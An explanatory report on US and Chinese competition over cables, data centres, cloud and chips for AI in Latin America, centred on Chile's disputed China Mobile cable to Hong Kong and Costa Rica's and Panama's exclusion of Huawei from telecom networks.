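# US and Chinese competition over AI infrastructure and cloud in Latin America

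## What AI in Latin America runs on, and who supplies it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America runs mostly on equipment and services from foreign companies. American firms such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have the largest share of this business. Chinese firms, above all Huawei and Alibaba, are the main alternative. The US and Chinese governments both treat the choice of supplier as a foreign policy issue. The United States presses countries in the region to buy American and to keep Chinese companies out of their infrastructure. China offers credit and lower prices, and objects to the American pressure. The buyers have their own concerns, such as cost, jobs and not depending too heavily on anyone.

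AI infrastructure has five layers: undersea cables, data centres, cloud services, specialised chips, and AI models. A country can buy each layer from a different supplier, and the supplier's power over its customer differs from layer to layer.

### Following one request

When a nurse in São Paulo asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to a local internet provider. The route from there depends on where the model runs. If the chatbot's maker rents machines in São Paulo, the request may travel only a few kilometres. If the machines are in Virginia, it travels through an undersea cable, perhaps one of those near Fortaleza that link Brazil with Europe and North America, according to the LatinAmerican Post. A nurse in Santiago would similarly depend on cables along the Pacific coast.

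Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10,000-kilometre route adds roughly a tenth of a second to the round trip. Someone waiting for a summary will barely notice the delay, but a program that makes dozens of calls in a row to a distant server will slow down badly. EdgeUno (2025), which sells server space in the region, argues for local servers for this reason.

The operator of an undersea cable can see how much data passes through it, when, and between which networks, but cannot read encrypted data. A cable needs permission to land at each end, so either government can block it before it is laid. Cutting a country off afterwards is harder if it has several cables, because traffic can take another route.

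The cable connects to a data centre, a building full of servers that need a lot of power and cooling. Some data centres belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale. Others are colocation centres, whose owners lease space and electricity to tenants who bring their own machines. The owner cannot easily see what a tenant computes, but it can end the lease or switch off the power.

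Inside the building, the request reaches a cloud service, which rents out computing and storage. Providers group their data centres in one area into a cloud region, and customers choose which region to use. Software in the data centre has to decrypt the notes to summarise them. The companies that run the chatbot and the cloud therefore handle readable text, at least briefly, and a government with legal power over either company can demand whatever data that company keeps. The cloud provider can also suspend a customer's account within minutes.

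The server then passes the text to AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. The trained model works out its answer one fragment of a word at a time, a step engineers call inference. The chip's designer learns nothing about the patient, but the designer's government can control future purchases, because under an export control a seller needs a licence before sending listed goods abroad. If Washington stops issuing licences, accelerators already in São Paulo will keep working, but the hospital will face a shortage when it wants more or the old ones fail.

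The last component is the model. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the trained parameters on machines that it or its partners run, and can log questions, refuse some of them, or block whole countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a prominent publisher of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the hospital runs a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer cannot recall it and never has to see the notes, but the hospital still has to obtain the accelerators.

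### Capacity in use and capacity announced

Latin America has more than 500 data centres with about 1,450 megawatts of installed capacity, measured by the electrical power they can draw, according to Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush*. That is less than a third of Northern Virginia's 4,900 megawatts. Brazil has 37.3% of the region's facilities, Chile and Mexico 11.6% each, Argentina 8.2% and Colombia 7.1%. Brazil's share of capacity is larger, at about 48%, according to Equinix's *Brazil* (2026). Equinix runs data centres in Brazil and was promoting the country, but the two figures are compatible if Brazilian facilities are larger than average.

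Elsewhere, capacity is concentrated in a few cities. *Latin America's Digital Infrastructure Revolution* (2026) puts Santiago's capacity at about 198 megawatts and the Mexican state of Querétaro's at over 160. Even the number of data centres is uncertain. The industry association told reporters that Querétaro had 14, while the state government listed 19 permits, according to Agência Pública's *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America* (2025). Capacity figures also go out of date quickly. Mexico's rose from 115 megawatts in 2024 to nearly 280 in 2025, according to Americas Quarterly.

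Announcements are a poor guide to what AI in Latin America runs on and who supplies it. In 2024 the Brazilian operator Scala announced a project in Rio Grande do Sul that would be the largest data centre in Latin America, at a cost of at least $50 billion. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) reports that it was still not complete in April 2026. Americas Quarterly expects annual data-centre investment in the region to reach nearly $10 billion by 2029, so this one project would cost as much as about five years of regional investment at that rate.

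After protests over water use during a drought, Google redesigned its planned data centre in Canelones, Uruguay, to use air cooling. It broke ground once Uruguay's environment ministry had approved the new plan in July 2024. Google has since removed Uruguay from its public list of upcoming cloud regions, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026), while Americas Quarterly still lists the $850 million building as under construction. These reports can both be right, because a company can build a data centre without offering local customers a cloud region in it.

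How much of this capacity runs AI is harder to establish, mainly because cloud providers' public interfaces show whether a type of GPU is available in a given place but not how many there are (OECD, *AI compute*). Two market figures allow a rough estimate. Hristova's *Latin America's data centre boom* (2026) reports that hyperscale capacity in the region rose from 35 megawatts in 2020 to 202 in 2025. ABI Research's *Hyperscaler AI Active Capacity by Region* (2026) puts hyperscalers' AI capacity worldwide at 6.7 gigawatts in 2025. If all 202 megawatts ran AI, which is unlikely, the region would have 3% of the total. The data don't support an estimate much more precise than "a few per cent at most", because the two sources count different things and hyperscalers also rent space in other companies' data centres.

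ABI Research forecasts faster growth for Latin America than for any other region, at 31% a year to 2035 against 22.1% for the world. Over ten years, those rates would double the region's share from a few per cent, but it would remain small, and most of the world's new AI capacity would go to North America and Asia.

### American and Chinese shares of the cloud

Latin America's share of the world cloud market is also small, though larger than its share of AI computing. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates in its *Frost Radar* that the region accounts for 4.5% of world spending on rented computing and software platforms, or about $14 billion in 2025.

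Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market, according to *Leading the Cloud Race in Latin America*, a summary of an earlier edition of the Frost & Sullivan study. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, published the summary on its own website, and it gives no percentages. The three companies also lead worldwide. In 2024 Amazon had 37.7% of the world market for rented computing and storage, Microsoft 23.9% and Google 9.0%, against 7.2% for Alibaba and 4.1% for Huawei, according to Gartner (2025). These figures probably overstate the Chinese companies' position in Latin America, since both earn much of their cloud revenue in China. *Cloud Market Share Trends*, from Synergy Research Group, defines the market more broadly and puts the three American companies' share of world spending at 63% in the third quarter of 2025.

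Huawei looks much stronger when measured by availability zones, the separate sites that make up a cloud region. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, counted twelve Huawei zones in December 2025, spread over Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Peru and Argentina, and concluded that Huawei leads in Latin America. *Huawei acelera su expansión en Cloud e IA en América Latina* (Cueva, 2026) likewise gives Huawei twelve data centres in September 2026. American companies have also been building. S&P Global, which tracks five American providers and Alibaba but not Huawei, found 17 cloud regions in Latin America in January 2026, up from eight in 2023.

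Zones show where a company has chosen to build, but they are weak evidence of how many customers it has or how large the sites are. Huawei did have real sales early on. Huawei Cloud's *Canalys* (2021), a company press release, cites a market survey that placed Huawei among the region's top four providers at the end of 2020, about a year after it opened in Chile, Brazil and Mexico. It seems likely that American companies sell most of the region's cloud computing and that Huawei is a serious competitor with unusually wide coverage.

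The American lead in accelerators is close to total. Nvidia had 92% of the data-centre GPU market in 2023, according to a figure the World Bank cites. Huawei makes its own accelerators, the Ascend line, but in June 2026 it was still studying whether to install its newest ones in Latin America and would not give a date, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

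### Owner, operator, chips and law

A data centre in Santiago can have a Brazilian landlord, run an American company's cloud on Nvidia chips, and hold the records of Chilean patients. Chile's government has authority over the site under the territorial principle, because it is on Chilean soil. The American government can also claim authority under the nationality principle, which allows a state to give orders to its own companies wherever they work. It also has some control over future chip deliveries.

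Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often such claims overlap. They searched country by country for data-centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, and by the third quarter of 2024 had found 775 in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each project they recorded the operator, meaning whoever ran the site or provided the cloud service there. They used the amount invested as a substitute for computing power, which few projects disclose.

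| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but their projects are the expensive ones. Outside China, Chinese companies account for only 1% of the investment. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the GPUs used American designs. A government that owns its data centre and hires a local operator can therefore still be exposed to American export controls.

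The researchers use the operator figures to estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. About 54% of capacity is on American soil, and American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, measured by investment (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76).

The estimate of the American share could be too low or too high. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, and American companies account for about 75% of the rest, so their share of the total could be higher than estimated. It could also be lower, because there is little public information on Chinese projects and the dataset may miss some of them. Chile is the only Latin American country where the dataset lists both American and Chinese operators, yet by Interconnected's count Huawei already had cloud zones in Brazil and Mexico in July 2023. The dataset is therefore weak evidence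 of how large the Chinese presence in the region is, though it is good evidence that local buildings often have foreign operators.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a much higher figure for the two powers together. It reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. That share covers only computing for hire, while Richardson and colleagues also count state supercomputers and planned projects, many without a named operator, and leave out the United States.

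### The CLOUD Act and the National Intelligence Law

The United States and China both have laws that build on the nationality principle. Under the American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, an investigator can serve a warrant, court order or subpoena on an American provider for a user's stored conversations. The provider must hand over data that it holds or controls, even if the server is in São Paulo. If complying would break Brazilian law, the provider can ask an American court to weigh the conflict and decide whether it must comply.

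The Act's reach is in dispute. American providers now sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe, with separate sites and sometimes local partners, partly to reassure customers who worry about the Act. S&P Global's analysts consider it an open question whether these arrangements give real protection. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the customer has the key, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. It helps less with AI because models ordinarily need unencrypted text.

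China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. It requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, but does not specify how it applies to foreign subsidiaries. The Cipher Brief's *Who's Really Winning the Global 5G and Cloud Computing Race* interprets the law to mean that Chinese cloud companies must comply with government demands, and Richardson and colleagues also treat Chinese law as covering data stored abroad. Huawei has long denied that the law could force it to build secret access into its equipment. Critics reply that the wording matters less than the lack of an independent court where a Chinese company could challenge an order, which seems the stronger argument. American providers can contest warrants, and sometimes do so in public.

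Evidence of actual abuse in Latin America is scarce. *Huawei's Expansion in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), from the United States Institute of Peace, found clear evidence of bribery and of selling below cost to win market share, but no evidence, or even suspicion, of data leaks, back doors or sabotage. The second finding carries some weight because the institute, which Congress founded and funds, had little reason to go easy on Huawei. It cannot settle the question, since a secret request from an intelligence service would leave little for outside researchers to find.

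Both laws concern access to information, and neither gives a government the power to switch off a service. That power comes from export controls, sanctions and the terms on which companies sell. Host governments also have powers of their own. *Microsoft's cloud licensing practices face scrutiny in Brazil after UK findings* (Baumert, 2026) reports that Brazil's competition authority was investigating Microsoft's cloud licensing in January 2026. But host governments cannot remove a foreign government's claim to data through data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, because it moves the server without changing the operator's nationality.

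### What Washington and Beijing want

In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy against outside powers in the Americas. In the passages that Interconnected quotes, the administration tells officials who deal with the region to help American companies win contracts. It says that agreements with the most dependent countries "must be sole-source contracts for our companies", and that the United States should try "to push out foreign companies that build infrastructure in the region". The passages do not name China but almost certainly refer to it. For AI in particular, Washington has added the American AI Exports Program, which packages American chips, cloud and models for sale abroad, and Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI.

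On March 7, 2026, Trump hosted twelve Latin American and Caribbean leaders in Florida for the Shield of the Americas summit. Its stated purpose was a coalition against drug trafficking and organised crime, but *China in Latin America* (Wright-Lee, 2026) reports that Trump also declared in his speech that the United States would not let hostile foreign influence gain a foothold in the hemisphere. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, replied that third parties should not interfere in China's relations with the region and that its countries must choose their own path. In a message to another regional summit that month, Xi Jinping promised that China would always be a good friend and partner.

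Chinese state banks lend money for digital infrastructure in developing countries, often on condition that the borrower spends it with particular Chinese firms, according to the Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*. A company such as Huawei then supplies the network, data centre, software and maintenance together, reportedly at 30 to 40% below American and European prices. The think tank counted over 750 such projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, worth more than $70 billion. Buying everything from one company makes it hard to switch suppliers later. New lending has also tapered off since 2020, so governments may not get the terms that earlier borrowers did.

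China also has a diplomatic offer on AI. Its government calls AI a "global public good" and promises rules made through the UN, shared knowledge and help with infrastructure, the LatinAmerican Post reports. In July 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Officials in the region have compared the American plan for AI to a "digital Monroe Doctrine", but they have also warned that buying a whole Chinese system could simply move their dependence from Washington to Beijing.

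Some in the region would rather not choose between the US and China. AS/COA's *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race* recommends digital non-alignment, which means buying from both powers while building enough capacity at home to depend on neither. Leaders close to Trump also have reasons to keep ties with China. In March 2026, Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, said he was aligned with the Trump administration on fighting crime but ruled out moving away from China, because Ecuador could not risk a quarrel with its second-largest trading partner.

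## Chile: the proposed cable to Hong Kong and the Google cable to Australia

Chile sells more to China than to any other country, but its internet traffic to China travels through the United States. Chilean governments have wanted a cable straight across the Pacific since 2016. Google and a Chilean state company are now building one to Australia. China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned company, has offered to lay another to Hong Kong for about $500 million. Chile approved the first step of that project in January 2026, withdrew the approval two days later after an American warning, and has been reviewing the plan since.

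### The first plan: Shanghai, then Sydney

In January 2016, Chile approached China with a proposal for a cable from Valparaíso to Shanghai. Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to China, writes in Responsible Statecraft's *Chile, meet Donroe* that the two governments signed a memorandum and commissioned two pre-feasibility studies, and that a new Chilean government took up the plan again in 2018. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Huawei studied three possible routes, all ending in Shanghai.

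Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, visited Santiago in April 2019 and, in Heine's words, "read Chile's government the riot act". Chile gave in to the pressure and dropped the project. It then chose a 13,000-kilometre route to Sydney by way of Auckland, which Japan had proposed. According to the Lowy Institute, observers took this as a snub to China, though the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio also saw "a certain independence" from both powers. The Chilean government still presented the Australian link mainly as a gateway to Asia, which had been its original aim. The route had no builder until 2024, when Google took it on.

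### The concession and the visas

The Chinese plan returned in late 2025 as the Chile China Express. The applicants were China's three big state telecom operators, according to El Ciudadano's *Chinese Ambassador Dismisses Concerns Over Submarine Cable*, and China Mobile's local affiliate, CMI Chile, was to hold the concession. They applied on November 26, and Juan Carlos Muñoz, the minister for transport and telecommunications, later told deputies that the government had known nothing about the project before then. His statement is hard to reconcile with Fundación Andrés Bello's *Chile pushes China-backed submarine cable, raising regional concerns*, which described the cable in October 2025 and criticized the lack of information about its financing, members and contract terms.

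On January 27, 2026, Muñoz signed a decree that gave CMI Chile a 30-year concession for a cable between Hong Kong and Concón, a seaside town near Valparaíso. The minister called this the first of 13 steps, according to CNN Chile reports that TVR republished. The decree also needed legal clearance from the Comptroller General, which it never got. Muñoz annulled it on January 29, and the ministry cited technical errors. China's environment ministry authorised work on the first section of the cable the same day, according to Convergencialatina's *China authorizes submarine cable works to Chile on Jan 29* (2026).

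Technical errors were at most part of the reason for the withdrawal. In March, Muñoz told a Senate committee about three American warnings. The first came from an embassy official, who told Guillermo Petersen, chief of staff at the telecommunications undersecretariat, that the cable was a security risk and that seven cyberattacks from China had hit companies in Chile. Muñoz informed the president's office and suggested annulling the signature while the government gathered more information. The US ambassador, Brandon Judd, and a senior State Department official, Michael Kozak, later repeated the warning. Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president whose term was about to end, said he had ordered the withdrawal himself after the United States threatened long-term consequences (Ortiz-Freuler, 2026, *Chile turned to China for an undersea cable. The U.S. said no*). Muñoz and Boric disagree about whose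 idea the withdrawal was, but both say an American warning came first.

The withdrawal did not satisfy Washington, perhaps because the project could still go ahead. Muñoz had cancelled only the signature on the decree, and China Mobile's application remained under evaluation, according to the reports on TVR. On February 20 the State Department revoked the visas of Muñoz, Petersen and the telecommunications undersecretary, Claudio Araya, and also barred their immediate families. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had "compromised critical telecommunications infrastructure and undermined regional security", as Mufarech and Gonzalez reported in *US Revokes Visas For Chile Officials Over China Cable Plan*. Chile is the only country in the region whose citizens generally need no visa to visit the United States, so the penalty was unusual for such a close partner.

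Chile's foreign minister called the accusation "absolutely false" and sent a protest note, and China's embassy called Washington's conduct "hegemonic", according to MercoPress' *Chile* (2026). Judd replied on February 23 that the United States had exhausted diplomacy and that Chile had not been open about the project despite specific warnings, Newsday (2026) reported. Muñoz confirmed the warnings in testimony. Boric's officials also knew that sanctions were possible, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in August in *Cable chino*, a post on the Chilean forum Portalnet.

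The dispute then disrupted the handover of power. Boric claimed to have told the president-elect, José Antonio Kast, about the American threats by phone on February 18. Kast, a right-winger with good relations with the White House, denied that he had been properly briefed and demanded a retraction. When Boric refused at a meeting on March 3, Kast walked out and suspended the handover talks, as AFP's *Chinese cable project opposed by US sparks row in Chile* (2026) describes. Kast also complained about missing information on public finances and last-minute appointments, MercoPress reported. The two men made peace on March 8, three days before the inauguration, according to AFP's *Chile leaders bury the hatchet after cable project clash* (2026).

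### The review under Kast

Around the time of the inauguration, Ambassador Judd announced that the Chinese cable project was over. Radio Nuevo Mundo (2026) reported that a Chilean deputy, Cuello, asked the Foreign Ministry whether Judd had given the government instructions. Kast's government did not formally end the project. In July, the telecom regulator, Subtel, was asking China Mobile for more information while the government looked at the security implications, according to El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026).

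China Mobile's representatives met the new telecommunications undersecretary in August. Ex-Ante's *Cable chino* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Subtel had raised more than seven points about cybersecurity and data protection, and the Foreign Ministry and the undersecretariat for the armed forces were also examining the project. According to Puranoticia's *Biministro De Grange descarta presiones de EE. UU.* (2026), Louis de Grange, the minister now responsible, played down the American warnings and described both the United States and China as strategic partners. He said the application was following its normal course.

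In November Kast left on a trip to Asia that included China. According to Vicuña (2026), in *China Mobile reafirma planes de inversión en Chile*, China Mobile reaffirmed its plans just before the trip, and the cable might also be extended elsewhere in the region. BioBioChile reported on November 16 that Kast's government had left the cable off its priorities for the trip. A day later Gilberto Aranda, an academic at the University of Chile, predicted in El Mostrador's *Gilberto Aranda* (2026) that Chile would put the project on hold to avoid upsetting Washington. Subtel was still studying the file in mid-November.

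### Humboldt, the cable that is going ahead

Google's cable, called Humboldt, will run 14,800 kilometres from the Valparaíso region to Sydney through French Polynesia. Google is building it with Desarrollo País, a Chilean state company. Value The Markets' *Google partners with Chile to deploy a trans-Pacific submarine cable* puts the cost at $300 million to $550 million, of which Chile pays $25 million, or roughly 5 to 8%. The partners expect to open it in 2027.

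In June 2026 the project won approval to install its cable in Chile. The cable will land at Santo Domingo, on the coast south of Valparaíso, and will also connect to Panama City, according to *Aprueban instalación de cable submarino que unirá a Chile con Asia-Pacífico* (Vega Martinez, 2026). The article puts the investment at just over $11 million, which presumably covers only the works in Chile. Ex-Ante's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026) reported the same day that construction was advancing while the Chinese application was making no progress.

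In August, Google announced three more cable systems to link Chile with the United States and the Caribbean, according to *Cómo es el cable submarino de Google que conecta Chile con Panamá* (Jofré, 2026). Chile will therefore have more cables and routes by the end of the decade, but Google will own or share most of the new cables.

### What the owner of a cable can do

An undersea cable comes ashore at a landing station, where equipment converts its light into signals for networks on land. Whoever runs the station can split off a little of the light and copy all the traffic without slowing it down. The government of the country where the station is located can order the operator to do this. Spies can also tap a cable on the seabed, but that is much harder, so most of the risk of interception is at the landing stations.

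Encryption keeps most of the content unreadable, but a copy of the cable's traffic still reveals which addresses were communicating, when, how much data they sent, and often the name of the website. If a mining company suddenly exchanges a lot of data with a bank and a law firm, that alone can hint at its plans. Some older email, phone and industrial systems also send data unencrypted, and an intelligence service can store encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it later. A large customer that leases a whole channel on the cable can encrypt the addresses too, if it uses its own equipment and keeps the keys.

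Encryption cannot stop a cable's owner from refusing to sell capacity, raising the price or switching the cable off. The only real protection against that is having other cables. Chile has at least three international cables, all leading to North America, according to eNCA's *The Chinese cable that could trip up Chile's new leader*. Losing a Chinese cable would therefore reduce Chile's international capacity but leave it connected to the world.

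A cable's owner has less power to attract traffic from other countries. *Chile-Hong Kong Submarine Cable*, an article in the US military's Southern Command magazine Diálogo Américas, warns that data from Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Ecuador could pass through the cable and be exposed to interception. But networks in those countries choose which cables to use, mostly on price and speed. They might well send traffic for Asia through Concón if China Mobile made it cheap, but they would have no reason to send traffic for Miami or Madrid through Hong Kong.

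The choice of cable makes little difference to the exposure of traffic bound for China, because the Chinese authorities can copy that traffic where it enters the country, whoever owns the cable. A Chinese cable would add exposure through China Mobile's equipment in Concón and by routing traffic for third countries, such as Japan, through Hong Kong.

### How much time a direct cable would save

The detour through the United States slows communication with Asia, as Heine argues, but by less than one might expect from a map. At the speed of light in glass fibre, every 100 kilometres of cable adds one millisecond to a round trip. Ortiz-Freuler gives the length of the Hong Kong cable as 20,000 kilometres, while Heine gives 11,000 miles, or about 17,700 kilometres. Heine's figure must be too low, because the shortest path over the earth's surface between Chile and Hong Kong is about 18,700 kilometres.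 A signal would take at least 200 milliseconds to make a round trip over a 20,000-kilometre cable.

The shortest path from Valparaíso to Los Angeles and on to Hong Kong is about 20,550 kilometres. Cables are longer than the shortest path because they avoid obstacles and stop along the way. The proposed Hong Kong cable would be 7% longer than its shortest path, and Humboldt, which stops in French Polynesia, is 30% longer than its own. Where no cable length is available, adding 7% and 30% to the shortest distance gives a range for the length of each indirect route.

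| Route from Valparaíso to Hong Kong | Cable length (km) | Minimum round trip (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20,000 | 200 |
| Through Los Angeles | 22,000–26,700 | 220–267 |
| Through Sydney, on Humboldt | 22,700–24,400 | 227–244 |

A direct cable would save 20 to 67 milliseconds, or 9 to 25% of the delay. The saving would be somewhat larger for traffic that now goes through Florida and then across the United States. It could matter to a financial trader or to a program that calls a server in Asia repeatedly, but it would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot that runs in Hong Kong. The cable would not reduce the delay for a Chilean whose chatbot runs in Santiago or Virginia.

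Humboldt would cut the round trip to Australia to about 148 milliseconds, from at least 224 through Los Angeles. It would not make traffic to Hong Kong much faster, and might even be slightly slower than a good route through Los Angeles. The case for a Hong Kong cable therefore has to rest mainly on capacity, price and having a second route.

### The American security case

American officials say that a Chinese cable would endanger the region as well as Chile. This claim rests mainly on Chinese law. Toro and Brown (2026), in *From the Caribbean to the Pacific coast of South America*, describe undersea cables as part of China's strategy for controlling information flows and argue that its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gives the state further access to data. China Mobile is state-owned, so it would be even less able than a private company to refuse a request. Secrecy about the contract terms added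 to the concern, and people had objected to it months before Washington imposed any sanctions.

The evidence of wrongdoing is thinner. Judd spoke of intrusions into Chilean telecom systems by "foreign malicious actors" but gave no details in public. The seven attacks that the embassy described to Chilean officials were traced to Chinese internet addresses. One targeted a construction company, and the embassy pointed out that such firms compete with Chinese ones. An address in China does not prove that the Chinese government was behind an attack, since hackers often work through other people's machines. More importantly, the attackers reached Chile without a Chinese cable, so blocking the cable would not help prevent such attacks, though better defences at the companies would.

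China's ambassador, Niu Qingbao, denied that the cable posed any risk to regional security or to third parties. His denial alone proves little, but nobody has published evidence to contradict it, and a cable that hadn't been built could not have been used for spying. The American argument is about what China could do later. That is a legitimate reason to be careful with infrastructure that would last for decades, but it doesn't support Rubio's claim that three officials had already "compromised" anything.

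### The reply from Heine and Ortiz Freuler

Heine and Ortiz Freuler (2026), in *Untethering South America from US Cables After Rubio Pressures Chile in Trans-Pacific*, argue that Washington punished Chile for considering an option. Both favour a direct link to China. Ortiz Freuler co-initiated the Non-Aligned Tech Movement and also reported on the dispute for Rest of World. They point out that Chilean law obliges the government to examine foreign investment proposals. Heine adds that if the government refuses, the company can sue in Chile or before an international tribunal. Muñoz likewise told the Senate that the regulator cannot choose among companies that apply for such concessions.

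This is mostly right. When the visas were revoked, the decree had been void for three weeks, and the Comptroller had never cleared it. But "considering" is a little too mild, because Muñoz had signed a 30-year concession two months after the application arrived and before asking the security agencies about it. The penalty still fell on officials who were doing their jobs under Chilean law, after they had, at least for the time being, given Washington what it asked for.

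The two authors also argue that Chile depends on the United States for its international connections, and that Humboldt won't change this. Google is subject to American law, and the Treasury could in theory order it to cut off customers. The cable lands in Australia, which shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. They also cite Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed American surveillance of international communications, including those of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The public evidence of tapping in this region is therefore stronger against the United States than against China.

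The evidence that Washington could cut off access is weaker. The example given is a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who lost access to an email account after American sanctions. It shows that Washington can make a company deny a service to one person, which is much less than disconnecting a country. Chile also doesn't depend entirely on routes through the United States, because its traffic can travel over land to Brazil, which has a cable to Europe, EllaLink, that it backed after the Snowden leaks to avoid American landing points. But nearly all of Chile's direct international capacity leads to North America, and a cable that avoided the United States would reduce the risk of being cut off.

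Heine also finds it inconsistent for the United States to have some 30 cables to Asia and object to one for South America. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Washington has also objected to American companies' cables landing in Hong Kong. Google and Facebook dropped the Hong Kong end of their Pacific Light cable in 2020 after the US Justice Department opposed it. A Chilean cable to Tokyo or Singapore under different owners might have met less resistance, though that is a guess.

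In *La soberanía de los cables* (2026), a letter to the investigative outlet CIPER, Luciano Ahumada, who heads the school of informatics and telecommunications at Diego Portales University, argued that Chile should ask of every cable who physically controls it, who manages its systems, which countries have jurisdiction and what guarantees there are. He would apply the same tests to all owners. This seems sensible, and Google would face some awkward questions too, but it would not protect Chile from retaliation if China Mobile passed. Heine and Ortiz Freuler instead propose a consortium of Chinese and South American operators and governments, so that the pressure does not fall on a single country. They concede that the region is too divided for this at present.

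### Whether the pressure stopped the cable

If Muñoz and Boric are telling the truth, American pressure caused the annulment in January, and neither had an obvious reason to invent a story in which they gave way. The effect of the visa revocations is harder to judge. Aranda saw them as a warning to Kast's incoming government. That government has since moved slowly and kept the cable out of its diplomacy, but it has not rejected the project, despite Kast's closeness to the White House. The diplomat Heraldo Muñoz said in August that the episode was not over and that the American pressure did not serve Chile's interests, according to Cooperativa's *Heraldo Muñoz y el "cable chino"* (2026).

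Price and financing explain little of the outcome. China Mobile appears to have offered to pay for its own cable, while Humboldt costs the Chilean state $25 million. Domestic politics explains the bitter handover better than the outcome, since Boric's government withdrew the decree and Kast's has not restored it. Trade favors the Chinese cable, because any Chilean president would be reluctant to offend a country that bought more than $38 billion worth of Chilean goods in 2025, mainly copper, cherries and lithium.

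So far, US pressure has delayed the Hong Kong cable but not stopped it. In 2019 it ended the plan for a cable to Shanghai, and Chile found another route across the Pacific. The Hong Kong plan could also end, even without a formal decision, because the Humboldt cable is due to open in 2027 and will weaken the case for a second one. Kast also has good reasons not to decide. Approval could bring more US sanctions, while refusal could bring a lawsuit from China Mobile and a dispute with Beijing. His government can avoid both by prolonging the review with further requests for documents from the company.

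## Costa Rica and Panama: excluding Huawei from telecom networks

Costa Rica and Panama have gone further than Chile in keeping Chinese companies out of their networks. In August 2023 Costa Rica barred companies from supplying its 5G networks if their home country has not joined the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that China has not signed. In 2025 Panama left the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and worked with the United States to replace Huawei equipment at 13 sites. Huawei still does business in both countries. These disputes over phone networks also matter for AI, because a phone's request to a chatbot crosses such a network before it reaches a cable or a data centre. Much of the case against Huawei's radios also applies to Chinese cloud services.

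### The treaty test

Costa Rica's decree bars operators from building 5G networks with equipment from high-risk suppliers, including any company headquartered in a country outside the Budapest Convention. Members of the convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, agree to outlaw hacking and related crimes and to help each other investigate them. The decree excludes Huawei without naming it, because China has not joined the convention. An operator that uses such equipment for 5G would have at most five years to replace it, according to *Consideraciones acerca del “Reglamento sobre medidas de Ciberseguridad”* (2023), a letter of complaint to the responsible minister from INFOCOM, the telecom industry's chamber.

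Rodrigo Chaves, then president, justified the decree with a 2022 attack by the Russian ransomware group Conti, which shut down the treasury's payment systems and forced the government to pay teachers in advances. In Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica's 5G Network to Exclude China and Russia*, Chaves argues that Costa Rica could not have prosecuted the attackers in Russia because Russia is outside the convention. This is a good reason to want Russia to join, but it is a weak reason for choosing a radio supplier, because Conti broke into government computers and did not need Chinese telecom equipment. INFOCOM pointed out that the convention contains no security standards for networks, and that criminals in non-member countries could attack Costa Ricans whatever equipment the operators bought.

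The better argument for the test is that officials can apply it without proving anything about Huawei. Nearshore Americas' *Following Washington Meeting, Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Contracts* quotes Chaves as saying, "You're either part of this international cybersecurity agreement, or you're not." But the test sorts companies by nationality alone, so Sweden's Ericsson passes even if it makes a radio in China. RCR Wireless' *Costa Rican court suspends exclusion of Huawei as a 5G provider* lists South Korea, the home of Samsung, among the excluded countries. It also lists Brazil, although Brazil had joined the convention in 2022.

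The telecom regulator, SUTEL (2023), objected to a draft two weeks before the decree came out. It argued that the government had no legal basis for several of the new duties, and that older networks carry security risks too. It also noted that a 5G network can run "non-standalone", with new 5G antennas connected to an existing 4G core, the central system that manages calls and data. INFOCOM added that 80% of operators worldwide start this way, and that every operator in Costa Rica had some 4G equipment from the suppliers facing exclusion. A rule for future networks would therefore also force companies to replace equipment they had already paid for.

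### Washington's part in the decree

The plan for the decree predated Chaves's meeting with President Joe Biden in Washington on August 29, 2023, although reports at the time linked the two. The government had sent SUTEL its confidential draft by August 4, and INFOCOM heard of the decree on August 28. American officials may well have influenced the plan earlier. The United States had promised Costa Rica $25 million for cyber defence that March, so the government also had American funding to lose.

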